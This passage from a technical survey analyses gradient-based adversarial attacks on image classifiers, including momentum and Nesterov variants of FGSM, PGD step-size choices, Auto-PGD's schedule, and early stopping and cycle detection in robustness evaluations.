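The second line is the I-FGSM step with the accumulated gradient in place of the current one. With $\mu = 0$, it is the same as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, so $T$ steps in one direction take a pixel exactly to the edge of its budget. They tried decay factors $\mu$ from 0 to 2, and the attack transferred best to other models at around 1.0. At 1.0, $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far, with no decay.

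They also measured the angle between successive updates and found that MI-FGSM changes direction less than I-FGSM. They suggest that this steadiness helps the attack get out of small regions where only the surrogate makes mistakes. It may also help, they suggest, by producing larger changes to the image. With $\alpha = \epsilon/10$, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends only $0.4\epsilon$ from where it started, whereas one that moves the same way all ten times ends $\epsilon$ away.

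NI-FGSM adds one line before these two. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) credits it as the first attack to use Nesterov's idea. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, give the update in this form:

$$\tilde{x}^{t} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mu\,g^{t}$$

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\,g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(\tilde{x}^{t}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(\tilde{x}^{t}), y)\|_1}$$

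$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

The first line computes the look-ahead point $\tilde{x}^t$. The second takes the gradient there and adds it to the sum. The third moves the image from $x^t$, not from the look-ahead point. Because $g^0$ is zero, the first iteration is the same as in I-FGSM, and the attacks can differ only from the second iteration on.

NI-FGSM follows Nesterov's method only loosely. In the original method, the look-ahead point is where the old velocity alone would take the search. In NI-FGSM, the accumulated gradient alone would move every pixel by $\alpha$, because the attack applies the sign function before updating the image. The look-ahead step omits the sign function, so it shifts each pixel in proportion to its accumulated gradient, and this shift can be far more or far less than $\alpha$.

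Each iteration of NI-FGSM computes one gradient, like an iteration of PGD, but NI-FGSM needs more computation if an evaluator checks for success along the way. PGD's forward pass gives the network's output at the current image, so the check needs no extra pass. NI-FGSM's forward pass gives the output at the look-ahead point, so checking the image itself takes another forward pass. Running ten iterations and checking every new image, including the last, takes 21 passes (forward and backward) with PGD and 30 with NI-FGSM.

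### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose the image is a single number $x$ with loss $-(x-0.35)^2$, which peaks at 0.35. The attack starts at 0 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1$, and there is no limit on how far $x$ can change. In one dimension, dividing the gradient by its L1 norm gives +1 to the left of the peak and −1 to the right.

| Step | PGD: $x$ | MI-FGSM: sum $g$ | MI-FGSM: $x$ | NI-FGSM: look-ahead | NI-FGSM: sum $g$ | NI-FGSM: $x$ |
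|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

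PGD gets close to the peak at 0.35, then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4 because its fixed step of 0.1 can't land on the peak. MI-FGSM reaches 0.4 with a gradient sum of +4, which takes four negative gradients to cancel. In that time the image moves to 0.7, where the loss is as low as it was at the start. NI-FGSM's look-ahead point is already past the peak at step 3, when the image is still at 0.2. Its gradient sum therefore starts to shrink earlier, and the image then stays between 0.3 and 0.4.

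The contrast remains when the steps use the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the sign function is not its cause. With such steps, a decay factor of 1 and a small enough step size, heavy-ball momentum on a quadratic peak oscillates forever, whereas the oscillations of Nesterov's method die out.

This example is simplified. In a real attack, the limit clips any overshoot that would leave the allowed region. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, MI-FGSM would stay at 0.4 through steps 5 to 8 while its sum decreased, and would then return to 0.3. Momentum also doesn't help in this example because there is only one peak.

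A second peak in the loss can reverse the ranking. Suppose the loss rises until 0.25, falls until 0.45, and then rises to a higher peak at 0.85. PGD keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.3. MI-FGSM reaches 0.3 with a sum of +3, crosses the dip with +1 left and continues towards the higher peak. NI-FGSM gets stuck between 0.2 and 0.3 because its look-ahead point lands in the dip, where negative gradients cancel its momentum. If the dip ended at 0.35, the look-ahead point would land beyond it and NI-FGSM would cross too. Looking ahead therefore prevents overshooting, but it can also trap the attack at a poor maximum that plain momentum would escape.

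### How far the look-ahead reaches

The published formula has a difficulty that the one-dimensional example doesn't show. When $x$ is a single number, a normalised gradient has size 1, so the look-ahead is at least as long as an ordinary step. For an image, the L1 norm sums the absolute values of the gradient's many entries.

Wang and colleagues test their attacks on 299 by 299 colour images, each with 268,203 values. Dividing a gradient by its L1 norm makes its absolute entries add up to 1, so they average 1/268,203. With $\mu = 1$, the absolute entries of the sum of nine such gradients average at most 9/268,203. The look-ahead before the tenth gradient therefore changes pixel values by at most about $\alpha/30{,}000$ on average, while the sign step changes every value whose summed gradient is nonzero by $\alpha$.

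Dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum makes the average magnitude of the entries 1, regardless of image size. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not measured, and give the average look-ahead as a multiple of $\alpha$.

| | L1 norm, 299 × 299 image | L1 norm, CIFAR-10 image | Mean absolute value, any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second gradient | 0.0000037 | 0.00033 | 1 |
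| Before the tenth gradient, at most | 0.000034 | 0.0029 | 9 |

In MI-FGSM, dividing every gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum makes no difference, because it only multiplies $g$ by a constant and leaves its sign unchanged. Dong and colleagues were right to say of MI-FGSM that "any distance measure is feasible". NI-FGSM uses the same formula, but its look-ahead step also depends on the size of $g$, so the constant matters there.

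Under the L1 norm, the look-ahead on a large image can be so small that it is lost to rounding. With $\epsilon = 16/255$ and ten iterations, the average shift before the second gradient is about $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ on the scale from 0 to 1. For pixel values above 0.5, that is less than half the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers, so rounding would erase a shift of that size. An attack that follows the formula literally should therefore behave almost exactly like MI-FGSM.

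Public implementations normalize the gradient differently. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, divides it by its mean absolute value, while ARES, a library for robustness testing, divides it by its L1 norm. (ARES can also average gradients over scaled copies of the image, but its default of one copy gives plain NI-FGSM.) In ARES, the look-ahead on a CIFAR-10 image averages at most 0.6% of a step, even at the last of the 20 default steps. Two evaluators who both report "NI-FGSM" may therefore have run different attacks, one of them close to MI-FGSM.

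Wang and colleagues give the L1 formula, but in their tests NI-FGSM transfers noticeably better than MI-FGSM to other ordinarily trained models. A shift of one thirty-thousandth of a step could hardly explain that difference, so the code behind those results probably used a different normalisation, one that gives the larger look-ahead.

However, the larger look-ahead can leave the allowed region. Torchattacks uses a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 by default. After the first step, a typical pixel is 2/255 from its original value, and the look-ahead adds 2/255 multiplied by the ratio of that pixel's gradient to the average. Any pixel with a gradient more than three times the average is outside the budget, unless it started too near the end of the valid range to make the full step. By the tenth gradient, if the nine earlier ones all had the same sign at each pixel, the average look-ahead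 would be 18/255, added to a change that could already be 8/255. If the signs were independent from step to step, the contributions would partly cancel and the average look-ahead would be about 6/255.

Both libraries clip the image but not the look-ahead point. The returned image is therefore always within the limit, but the Torchattacks version may choose its direction from gradients at images outside it. Whether this helps or hurts the attack would need to be tested. A gradient from far outside the limit seems a poor guide to the attacked network's loss within it, though this might matter less when the aim is to fool a different network.

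### Later variants

Several later attacks also measure gradients away from the current image but choose the point differently. Wang and colleagues asked whether the accumulated gradient is the best direction to look ahead, and their PI-FGSM uses only the most recent gradient instead. The formula as printed does not normalise this gradient, so the look-ahead distance depends on how steep the loss is.

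Their EMI-FGSM averages the gradients at 11 points spaced on both sides of the current image, along the direction of the previous average gradient. They report that both attacks transfer better than NI-FGSM, but EMI-FGSM computes 11 gradients per iteration and NI-FGSM computes one, so comparing them at equal iteration counts favours EMI-FGSM.

*MAPE* (2026) describes another attack, VNI-FGSM, which keeps the Nesterov look-ahead and corrects each gradient using the variance of gradients from the previous iteration. RAP, reviewed in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), also computes gradients at a displaced point, but chooses the displacement that is worst for the attacker. The aim is to end in a flat region, where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little.

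Li's 2021 attack combines Nesterov momentum with PGD's random start. It uses the rewritten form of Nesterov's method, which tracks the look-ahead point. Li says this saves gradient computations, although the standard form also needs only one per step. The rewritten form does remove the extra forward pass for checking success, because the network's output is already available at the tracked point. The attack also projects that point after every step, so it never computes a gradient outside the perturbation limit.

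Li runs the attack in cycles, and the step size falls along a cosine curve within each one. The next cycle begins with a large step from the image where the last one ended, whereas a PGD restart begins from a new random point. The pseudocode subtracts the sign of the loss gradient, which would lower the loss. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes raising the loss.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Nadam Optimizer* (2023) adapts Nadam, a training method that combines Nesterov's idea with a separate step size for each parameter. The attack computes its gradient at the current image, so checking for success needs no extra forward pass. To get the look-ahead effect, it adds the newest gradient a second time when forming the update direction. It then divides each entry of that direction by a measure of how large that pixel's past gradients were and scales the whole step to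 a fixed Euclidean length. The attack doesn't use the sign function, so pixels can move by different amounts.

Two other attacks drop the sign function to recover a convergence proof, though neither uses a look-ahead. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, start from the fact that the sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value. PGD can therefore be seen as gradient ascent in which the current gradient alone sets a separate step size for each pixel. Their attack, AdaMI, instead sets the step sizes from a running average of squared accumulated gradients. The earlier attack by Long and colleagues also uses past gradients to set a step size for each pixel, and it adjusts the decay factor at every iteration based on the size of the latest gradients. Both proofs assume a concave loss, so they rule out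 the failure in the two-pixel example above but do not cover the losses of real networks.

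## How step size affects an attack

A sign step moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$, regardless of how far the pixel is from the value that maximizes the loss. If $\alpha$ is too small, the attack runs out of iterations before the pixels reach those values, and if it is too large, the pixels keep overshooting them. Anyone who fixes $\alpha$ in advance has to balance these two risks, usually without knowing where the maxima are.

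Two fixed rules for setting the step size $\alpha$ are common. Transfer attacks usually divide the budget $\epsilon$ by the number of iterations $T$, so that $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced NI-FGSM with this rule. The paper lists a budget of 16, 16 iterations and a step of 1.6, but the rule gives 1.6 only for ten iterations. Robustness tests with PGD often use a fixed fraction of the budget instead, such as $\epsilon/4$. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of that size from a random start and describes the choice as consistent with common practice. The Torchattacks default of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255 is the same fraction.

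### Steps that are too small

The $\epsilon/T$ rule keeps an attack that starts at the original image within its budget, as Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, but it leaves no room for error. If $w$ of the $T$ steps go the wrong way, the pixel ends at

$$\epsilon\left(1 - \frac{2w}{T}\right)$$

because each wrong step costs its own length and also the length of the step that undoes it.

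With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $T = 10$, the rule gives $\alpha = 0.8/255$. A pixel that moves the wrong way twice ends at 4.8/255, or 60% of its budget. With steps of $\epsilon/4 = 2/255$, two wrong moves at the start put the pixel at −4/255, and it needs six of the remaining eight steps to reach +8/255. The table gives the final change to one pixel, in units of 1/255, when raising the pixel's value raises the loss.

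| Path of the pixel | $\alpha = \epsilon/T = 0.8$ | $\alpha = \epsilon/4 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0, all ten steps right | 8 | 8 |
| Starts at 0, first two steps wrong | 4.8 | 8 |
| Starts at 0, last two steps wrong | 4.8 | 4 |
| Starts at −4, all ten steps right | 4 | 8 |
| Starts at −8, all ten steps right | 0 | 8 |

The larger step does worse only in the third row. The pixel reaches its limit after four steps, clipping holds it there, and then two wrong steps take it halfway back. Larger steps reduce the effect of early mistakes but increase the effect of late ones.

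How much a shortfall matters depends on the loss. In the earlier two-pixel example, with a limit of 0.03 and a curved loss, I-FGSM took steps of 0.01 and raised the loss by 0.075, the maximum possible. It needed five steps because the second pixel moved in the wrong direction at first. Under the $\epsilon/T$ rule, each of the five steps would be 0.006. The second pixel would again move in the wrong direction once, so it would end at 0.018 instead of 0.03, and the loss would rise by 0.069.

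With a random start, each pixel begins anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ from its original value. Its best value may be up to $2\epsilon$ away, and the steps can always cover that distance only if $T\alpha$ is at least $2\epsilon$. The $\epsilon/T$ rule provides half of that. Even if every step went the right way, the half of the pixels that started on the wrong side of their original values would fall short of the limit. The average change in the right direction would be $0.75\epsilon$, compared with $\epsilon$ if the same steps had started from the original image. The rule therefore suits MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, which start at the original image, better than it suits PGD. Steps of $\epsilon/4$ are large enough for PGD with a random start, since ten can cover $2.5\epsilon$ and 20 can cover $5\epsilon$.

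Steps that are too short can make PGD weaker than FGSM, even though PGD computes many more gradients. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) reports this for a small neural network that classifies records of network traffic as normal or hostile. The inputs are tables of numbers, with each column rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Rajhans and Khawarev ran ten-step PGD at five step sizes and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3, so a lower average means a stronger attack. The average under FGSM was 0.713.

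| PGD step size | Distance ten steps can cover | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.679 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.674 |

Ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.1, so at every budget above 0.1 PGD cannot reach the limit, which FGSM reaches in one step. The distances in the middle column suggest that this shortfall, rather than the clipping at small budgets that Rajhans and Khawarev blame, explains why PGD is weaker than FGSM at small step sizes. PGD overtakes FGSM at a step size of 0.05, the first in the table that lets it reach the limit of the largest budget. An image attack with the same ratio of total distance to budget would have the same handicap, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the kind of data. The paper, however, calls the effect specific to rescaled tabular data. The numbers come from one run on one network,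 so the small difference between the last two rows means little.

### Steps that are too large

A large step does no harm to a pixel whose loss keeps rising all the way to the limit, because clipping holds it there. The trouble comes when the best value lies inside the interval. Suppose that near a maximum the loss falls by $c\,(\delta_i - m_i)^2$ as the change to pixel $i$ moves away from its best value $m_i$, regardless of the other pixels. With a fixed step, the pixel ends up alternating between two values that are $\alpha$ apart, one on each side of $m_i$. If $m_i$ is equally likely to be anywhere between them, the expected shortfall in the loss when the attack stops is

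$$\frac{c\,\alpha^2}{3}$$

for each such pixel. Halving the step cuts the shortfall to a quarter, and going from 2/255 to 0.8/255 cuts it to 16%. Pixels in a real network affect one another's best values, so the formula is only a guide to how the error grows with the step.

In the extreme case, the step is $2\epsilon$, so a pixel with a nonzero gradient lands on one end of its allowed interval wherever it started. PGD with this step therefore reaches only corners of the allowed region and cannot find a maximum inside it. Croce and Hein describe it as a kind of informed random search. It did worse than smaller steps against most of the defended models they tested, but best against several that seem to mask their gradients, where following the gradient closely helps little.

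In NI-FGSM, $\alpha$ also sets the length of the look-ahead. In the Torchattacks version, the average look-ahead could reach 18/255 by the tenth gradient. Steps of $\epsilon/T$ would cut it to at most 7.2/255 in a ten-iteration attack. The smaller step reduces the problem of measuring gradients outside the allowed region but doesn't remove it, because the look-ahead starts from an image that may already have moved by 7.2/255.

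Shrinking the step size during an attack makes sense because long steps are useful early, when pixel values still have to change a lot and mistakes are easy to correct, and short steps are useful late.

### Auto-PGD step by step

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to shrink its steps only when progress stalls. They criticized ordinary PGD because its step size is fixed, it behaves the same way whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000, and it doesn't react to whether the loss is rising. In Auto-PGD, the user chooses the number of iterations $N$ and the algorithm sets the rest.

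Auto-PGD's initial step size is $2\epsilon$, so the first step takes each pixel to one end of its interval. If the attack starts at the original image, this step produces the FGSM image. Auto-PGD keeps the image with the highest loss it has found, so from that start it cannot finish with a lower loss than FGSM.

**Momentum.** From the second step on, the attack computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move:

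$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The point $z^{t+1}$ is where PGD would go. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its last move. For example, if the first step moved a pixel with a budget of 8/255 from 0 to +8, in units of 1/255, and its gradient then turns negative, PGD with a step of $2\epsilon$ would send it to −8. Auto-PGD moves it down by 12 and adds back 2, leaving it at −2. The attack can therefore reach points inside the allowed region even when its steps are as long as the region is wide.

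This is a lighter form of momentum than the one in MI-FGSM, because it carries over past moves instead of past gradients, and their influence fades quickly. Away from the limits, a pixel eventually moves by $\alpha_t$ per step if its gradient keeps the same sign, and by $0.6\alpha_t$ if the sign flips at every step.

**The checkpoints.** Auto-PGD considers changing its step size only at certain iterations, $w_j = \lceil p_j N \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The fractions start at $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 0.22$ and continue with

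$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06)$$

The first period lasts 22% of the iterations. Each later period is three percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6%. For $N = 100$, the periods are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

**The two conditions.** At a checkpoint, the attack halves its step size if either of these is true:

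1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The attack keeps its initial step size past iteration 22 only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. The other condition is for attacks that pass this test without making overall progress, for example by repeatedly raising the loss for three steps and losing the gain on the fourth.

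Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss found so far. It then searches around that image with the shorter steps, rather than around the last image reached with the longer steps.

With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If the attack halves it at every checkpoint, seven halvings reduce it to 0.125/255. In a run of 100 iterations, halving at the checkpoint at 99 has no effect because it comes after the last gradient step. The range includes the step sizes set by both fixed rules above. If the loss on an image keeps rising, the attack can keep using a long step for much of the run.

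The spacing between checkpoints, where the step size can be halved, scales with the total number of iterations. A run of 1,000 iterations keeps its initial step of $2\epsilon$ until iteration 220, while a run of 100 may have halved its step seven times by iteration 93. The first 100 iterations of a long run therefore differ from a 100-iteration run, and an evaluator who stops a long run early gets a poorly tuned attack.

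The method that Croce and Hein call parameter-free has at least six constants: the first step of $2\epsilon$, the momentum weight, the 75% threshold and the three numbers in the checkpoint formula. They used the same six values for every model. Six years later, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) gives the same first step and threshold.

### The 2020 comparison with fixed steps

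Croce and Hein tested the schedule by attacking adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks came from Mądry and colleagues and from a later defence called TRADES, and each was attacked on 1,000 test images. The baseline was PGD with the same momentum term as Auto-PGD, run for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes: $2\epsilon$, $\epsilon$, $\epsilon/2$, $\epsilon/4$, $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/25$ and $\epsilon/100$. They ran Auto-PGD separately with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. For every run they tracked the best average loss and the lowest robust accuracy reached so far.

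In the fixed-step runs, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, except at very small step sizes, where it took longer and ended no higher. At a step size of $\epsilon/100$, a pixel needs at least 100 iterations to move from its original value to its limit.

Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than every fixed-step run at every budget. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, as expected from a schedule that spends longer on large steps. Auto-PGD also always achieved the lowest robust accuracy according to the paper's text, but "almost always" according to the caption to the graphs. Repeating the experiment using PGD without momentum gave similar results, though PGD's loss on MNIST was noticeably lower.

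The baseline in the main experiment had the same momentum, so momentum cannot explain the gap. The remaining differences are the changing step size and the return to the best point, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also had no baseline whose steps shrank on a schedule fixed in advance. The results are good evidence against a constant step size on these networks, but they don't show that adjusting the step to the attack's progress is better than shrinking it over time.

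A tester using a constant step size could try several values and keep the best, but that value may not suit another model. In a wider comparison on 43 models, the best constant step size varied between models.

### Later schedules and tuning

The constants in Auto-PGD appear to matter little. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) automatically searched for better checkpoint constants on five robust CIFAR-10 networks. They used ACG, an attack that has Auto-PGD's step-size rule but combines past and present gradients differently. Their values make the first period 43% of the run, shorten the next by 24 percentage points and set a minimum of 8%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack takes long steps for about twice as long as it does with the original constants.

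They then tried the new constants on nine robust models, including some for ImageNet, with two loss functions each. Changing only the constants lowered robust accuracy in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by at most 0.22 percentage points, and raised it in the other four, by up to 0.26 points. These small differences suggest that the original values were already close to the best possible for this type of schedule, at least on models like these.

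Other attacks shrink their steps without checking progress. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about images, reports that a fixed step lowers its loss steadily at first but later makes the attack swing between success and failure. (This attack minimises its loss, where PGD maximises one.) It multiplies the step size by a constant $\gamma$ below 1 at every iteration. A schedule of this kind can bring back the problem of steps that are too small, because the total distance it can cover, however long it runs, is less than

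$$\alpha_0\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-\gamma}$$

If the first step is $\epsilon/4$ and each later step is 0.9 times the one before, a pixel can travel up to $2.5\epsilon$ in total. With a factor of 0.7, it can travel at most $0.83\epsilon$, so a pixel that starts at its original value never reaches the perturbation limit of $\epsilon$. Steps that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ avoid this problem because their sum grows without bound.

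Tao and colleagues attribute the instability of sign-based transfer attacks to constant step sizes. Seen as gradient ascent, a sign step gives each pixel its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is that pixel's gradient. Near a maximum, $g_i$ approaches zero, so this effective step size grows when it should shrink. Their version of MI-FGSM instead divides each pixel's accumulated gradient by the larger of 1 and the greatest magnitude it has reached so far. A pixel then moves less when its accumulated gradient falls below its earlier peak. As with NI-FGSM, the printed formula divides the gradient by its L1 norm, which makes the entries so small that the attack would hardly change the image. The code presumably scales them differently.

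Their main evidence of instability is that I-FGSM, run on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, fooled an Inception v3 network 37.1% of the time with two iterations and only 15.5% of the time with 20. But under the $\epsilon/T$ rule, which they describe as the usual setting, each step is also ten times smaller with 20 iterations than with two. If a pixel's gradient changed sign at random, the pixel's typical final distance from its original value would be $\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$, which is $0.71\epsilon$ for two iterations and $0.22\epsilon$ for 20. These smaller changes could explain some of the drop without any overshooting.

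The test of their remedy has a similar weakness. With ten iterations, the remedy raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the Inception network from 36.3% to 41.3%. However, they also multiplied the basic step of $\epsilon/T$ by a factor between 2 and 4, chosen by search to balance transfer against how visible the change is. The improvement could come from the larger basic step, the shrinking steps or both. They also prove that the method converges for a concave loss when the basic step shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, but they keep it constant in the experiments. This work provides little evidence about white-box attacks, because ordinary I-FGSM already fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images.

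An attack can also vary its step size at random. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, describes WITCHcraft, a version of PGD that does this, and reports that this simple change substantially raises success rates. Like a random start, random step sizes make repeated runs follow different paths.

An evaluator can also search for good settings for each model, which takes more computation. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) argues that fixed step-size schedules and default settings make models look more robust than they are. It starts with an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a model, and makes the attack's loss function, update rule and step-size schedule adjustable. On 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller adversarial changes. Because the search covered all three choices at once, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the step size.

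## How many iterations an attack needs and what they cost

PGD usually breaks an image within a few steps or not at all. Doldo and colleagues measured this on 12 models from RobustBench, a public collection of defended classifiers. Five classify ImageNet photographs, three classify CIFAR-10 images, and four classify images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The budget $\epsilon$ was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. Every run started at the original image and took steps of $\epsilon/4$ for at most 1,000 iterations. Among the images that PGD broke, the median number of iterations was 2 for one model and 3 for the other 11.

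### Early successes and late ones

After three steps of $\epsilon/4$, no pixel has moved by more than three quarters of its budget, so at least half of the broken images had an adversarial example well inside the limit. The attack found it in the first few gradient steps.

A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches its limit at step 4 and stays there. After that, the attack can make progress only through pixels whose gradients change sign as other pixels move. Each of these may add little to the loss, so the loss levels off. An image that is misclassified only when nearly every pixel is at the correct end of its range may need many such corrections. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that PGD mostly fails on images where the smallest change that causes misclassification is close to $\epsilon$.

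Images that take hundreds of iterations to break are rare. On ConvNeXt-L, a large ImageNet model, broken images took 3.61 iterations on average. Since each took at least one, at most 2.6% of them can have needed 100 or more.

Doldo and colleagues also ran the attack on the seven CIFAR models with a limit of 500 iterations. Raising the limit to 1,000 added few successes. Out of 10,000 test images, the attack succeeded on nine more against one model, eight more against another, one more against a third and no more against the other four.

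*Geometry Is Not Robustness* records when 20-step PGD causes a network to misclassify images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It compares three copies of a small network, one trained normally and two trained against attacks with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each copy, the study attacked 3,000 correctly classified images from a single random start, with a budget of 0.1.

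Most of the ordinary network's failures came right after the first step. The failures of the network trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps, and the network trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20. The paper concludes that the step at which images fail separates levels of robustness more clearly than the average loss does. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, even though their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

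However, those accuracies are for a budget of 0.2, and the loss curves are for a budget of 0.1. At 0.1, the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so their similar loss curves are not surprising. About 85% of the images that the first network classified correctly survived three restarts at that budget, so surviving images must dominate its results too. The study covers one small network design and one dataset, and it gives the distribution of failure times only as a graph. Failure times also depend on the step size, so they are comparable only between runs with the same settings.

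### Surviving images take most of the computation

Suppose $N_b$ images break after an average of $m$ iterations and $N_s$ images survive all $T$. An attack that stops at the first success on each image runs

$$N_b\,m + N_s\,T$$

iterations in total. On ConvNeXt-L, about 9,665 images broke and 29,075 survived. The broken images made up a quarter of those attacked but used only about 35,000 of the 29.1 million iterations, or 0.12%.

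Without the stopping rule, the same attack would have run 38.7 million iterations, so stopping at the first success saves a quarter of the computation on this model. It saves far more on an undefended model, where the attack succeeds on almost every image. Doldo and colleagues report a median of three iterations for an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The saving shrinks as the defence improves, because the attack reaches the iteration limit on more images.

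Stopping at the first success cannot weaken a white-box test. It can strengthen a test that would otherwise check only the final image, because a later step may move the image back to a point that the model classifies correctly. In a transfer attack, further steps can be worthwhile because an image that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary may not fool another model.

### Why PGD goes in circles

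PGD doesn't always need to run every iteration on a surviving image. In the earlier one-dimensional example, it would alternate between 0.3 and 0.4 forever, because each step depends only on the current point. If PGD uses a fixed step size, no momentum and deterministic gradients, then once it returns to an earlier point it will only repeat the same steps, so the attack can stop there.

Such a return is certain eventually because the number of possible images is finite. With steps of $\epsilon/4$ from the original image, each pixel value has at most nine possible changes, from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$, if rounding and the limits of the valid pixel range are ignored. But a CIFAR-10 image then has up to $9^{3072}$ possible versions, a number with 2,932 digits, so this argument doesn't explain why cycles often appear within 100 steps.

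Doldo and colleagues suggest a geometric reason why the attack cycles. If the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the allowed region, the gradient keeps pointing towards it and clipping keeps returning the image to the region's boundary. The attack then jumps between boundary points on either side of the best one. They saw no cycles in the interior. Many cycles had only two points. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet.

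One attack on a CIFAR-10 model ended up alternating between two points, and the cosine similarity between its successive signed gradients settled near 0.7. Every entry in these gradients was +1 or −1, so about 15% of them, or some 460 of 3,072, changed sign at each step while the rest stayed fixed.

### Detecting a cycle

The algorithm by Doldo and colleagues adds two checks to the PGD loop:

1. Start with a change $\delta$ of zero and an empty record of past changes.
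2. Compute the gradient, take a sign step and project the result.
3. If the model now gives a wrong label, stop and report success.
4. If the new $\delta$ is already in the record, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise, add $\delta$ to the record and return to step 2, until the iteration limit.

Stopping at a repeated point gives the same result as running all the iterations. The remaining iterations would visit only points in the cycle, and the attack has already checked that the model classifies each of those correctly.

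Storing every $\delta$ would take about 600 MB for 1,000 changes to one 224 × 224 colour image, so the program stores a hash instead, a short code computed from $\delta$. Hashing the full array is slow because the data must move from the graphics processor to the main processor. The faster version multiplies $\delta$ by a fixed vector of random numbers, adds up the products and hashes the sum.

Two different changes can give the same hash, which makes the attack stop too early. Doldo and colleagues do not discuss this risk. Single-precision arithmetic has about 8.4 million numbers between one power of two and the next. If 1,000 different changes gave hashes spread evenly over such a range, the chance that at least two matched would be about 6%. A false match affects the measured accuracy only if the image would have broken later, which is rare. Requiring the next hash to match as well would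 make false matches very unlikely, but would take one more iteration.

Momentum removes the guarantee because the next step also depends on the accumulated gradient. In the one-dimensional example, MI-FGSM was at 0.5 after step 5 and again after step 10. Its gradient sum was +3 the first time, so it moved to 0.6, but −2 the second time, so it would move next to 0.4. Stopping at the repeated point would have ended the search while it was still reaching new points.

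A cycle detector for MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM would have to find a repeat of both the image and the accumulated gradient. Exact repeats of the accumulated gradient are much less likely, since its entries are not confined to a few values. If the step size changes, a repeat no longer guarantees a cycle, so the method doesn't suit Auto-PGD. It also doesn't suit classifiers with a random component, because their gradients can differ between two visits to the same point.

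### What cycle detection saves

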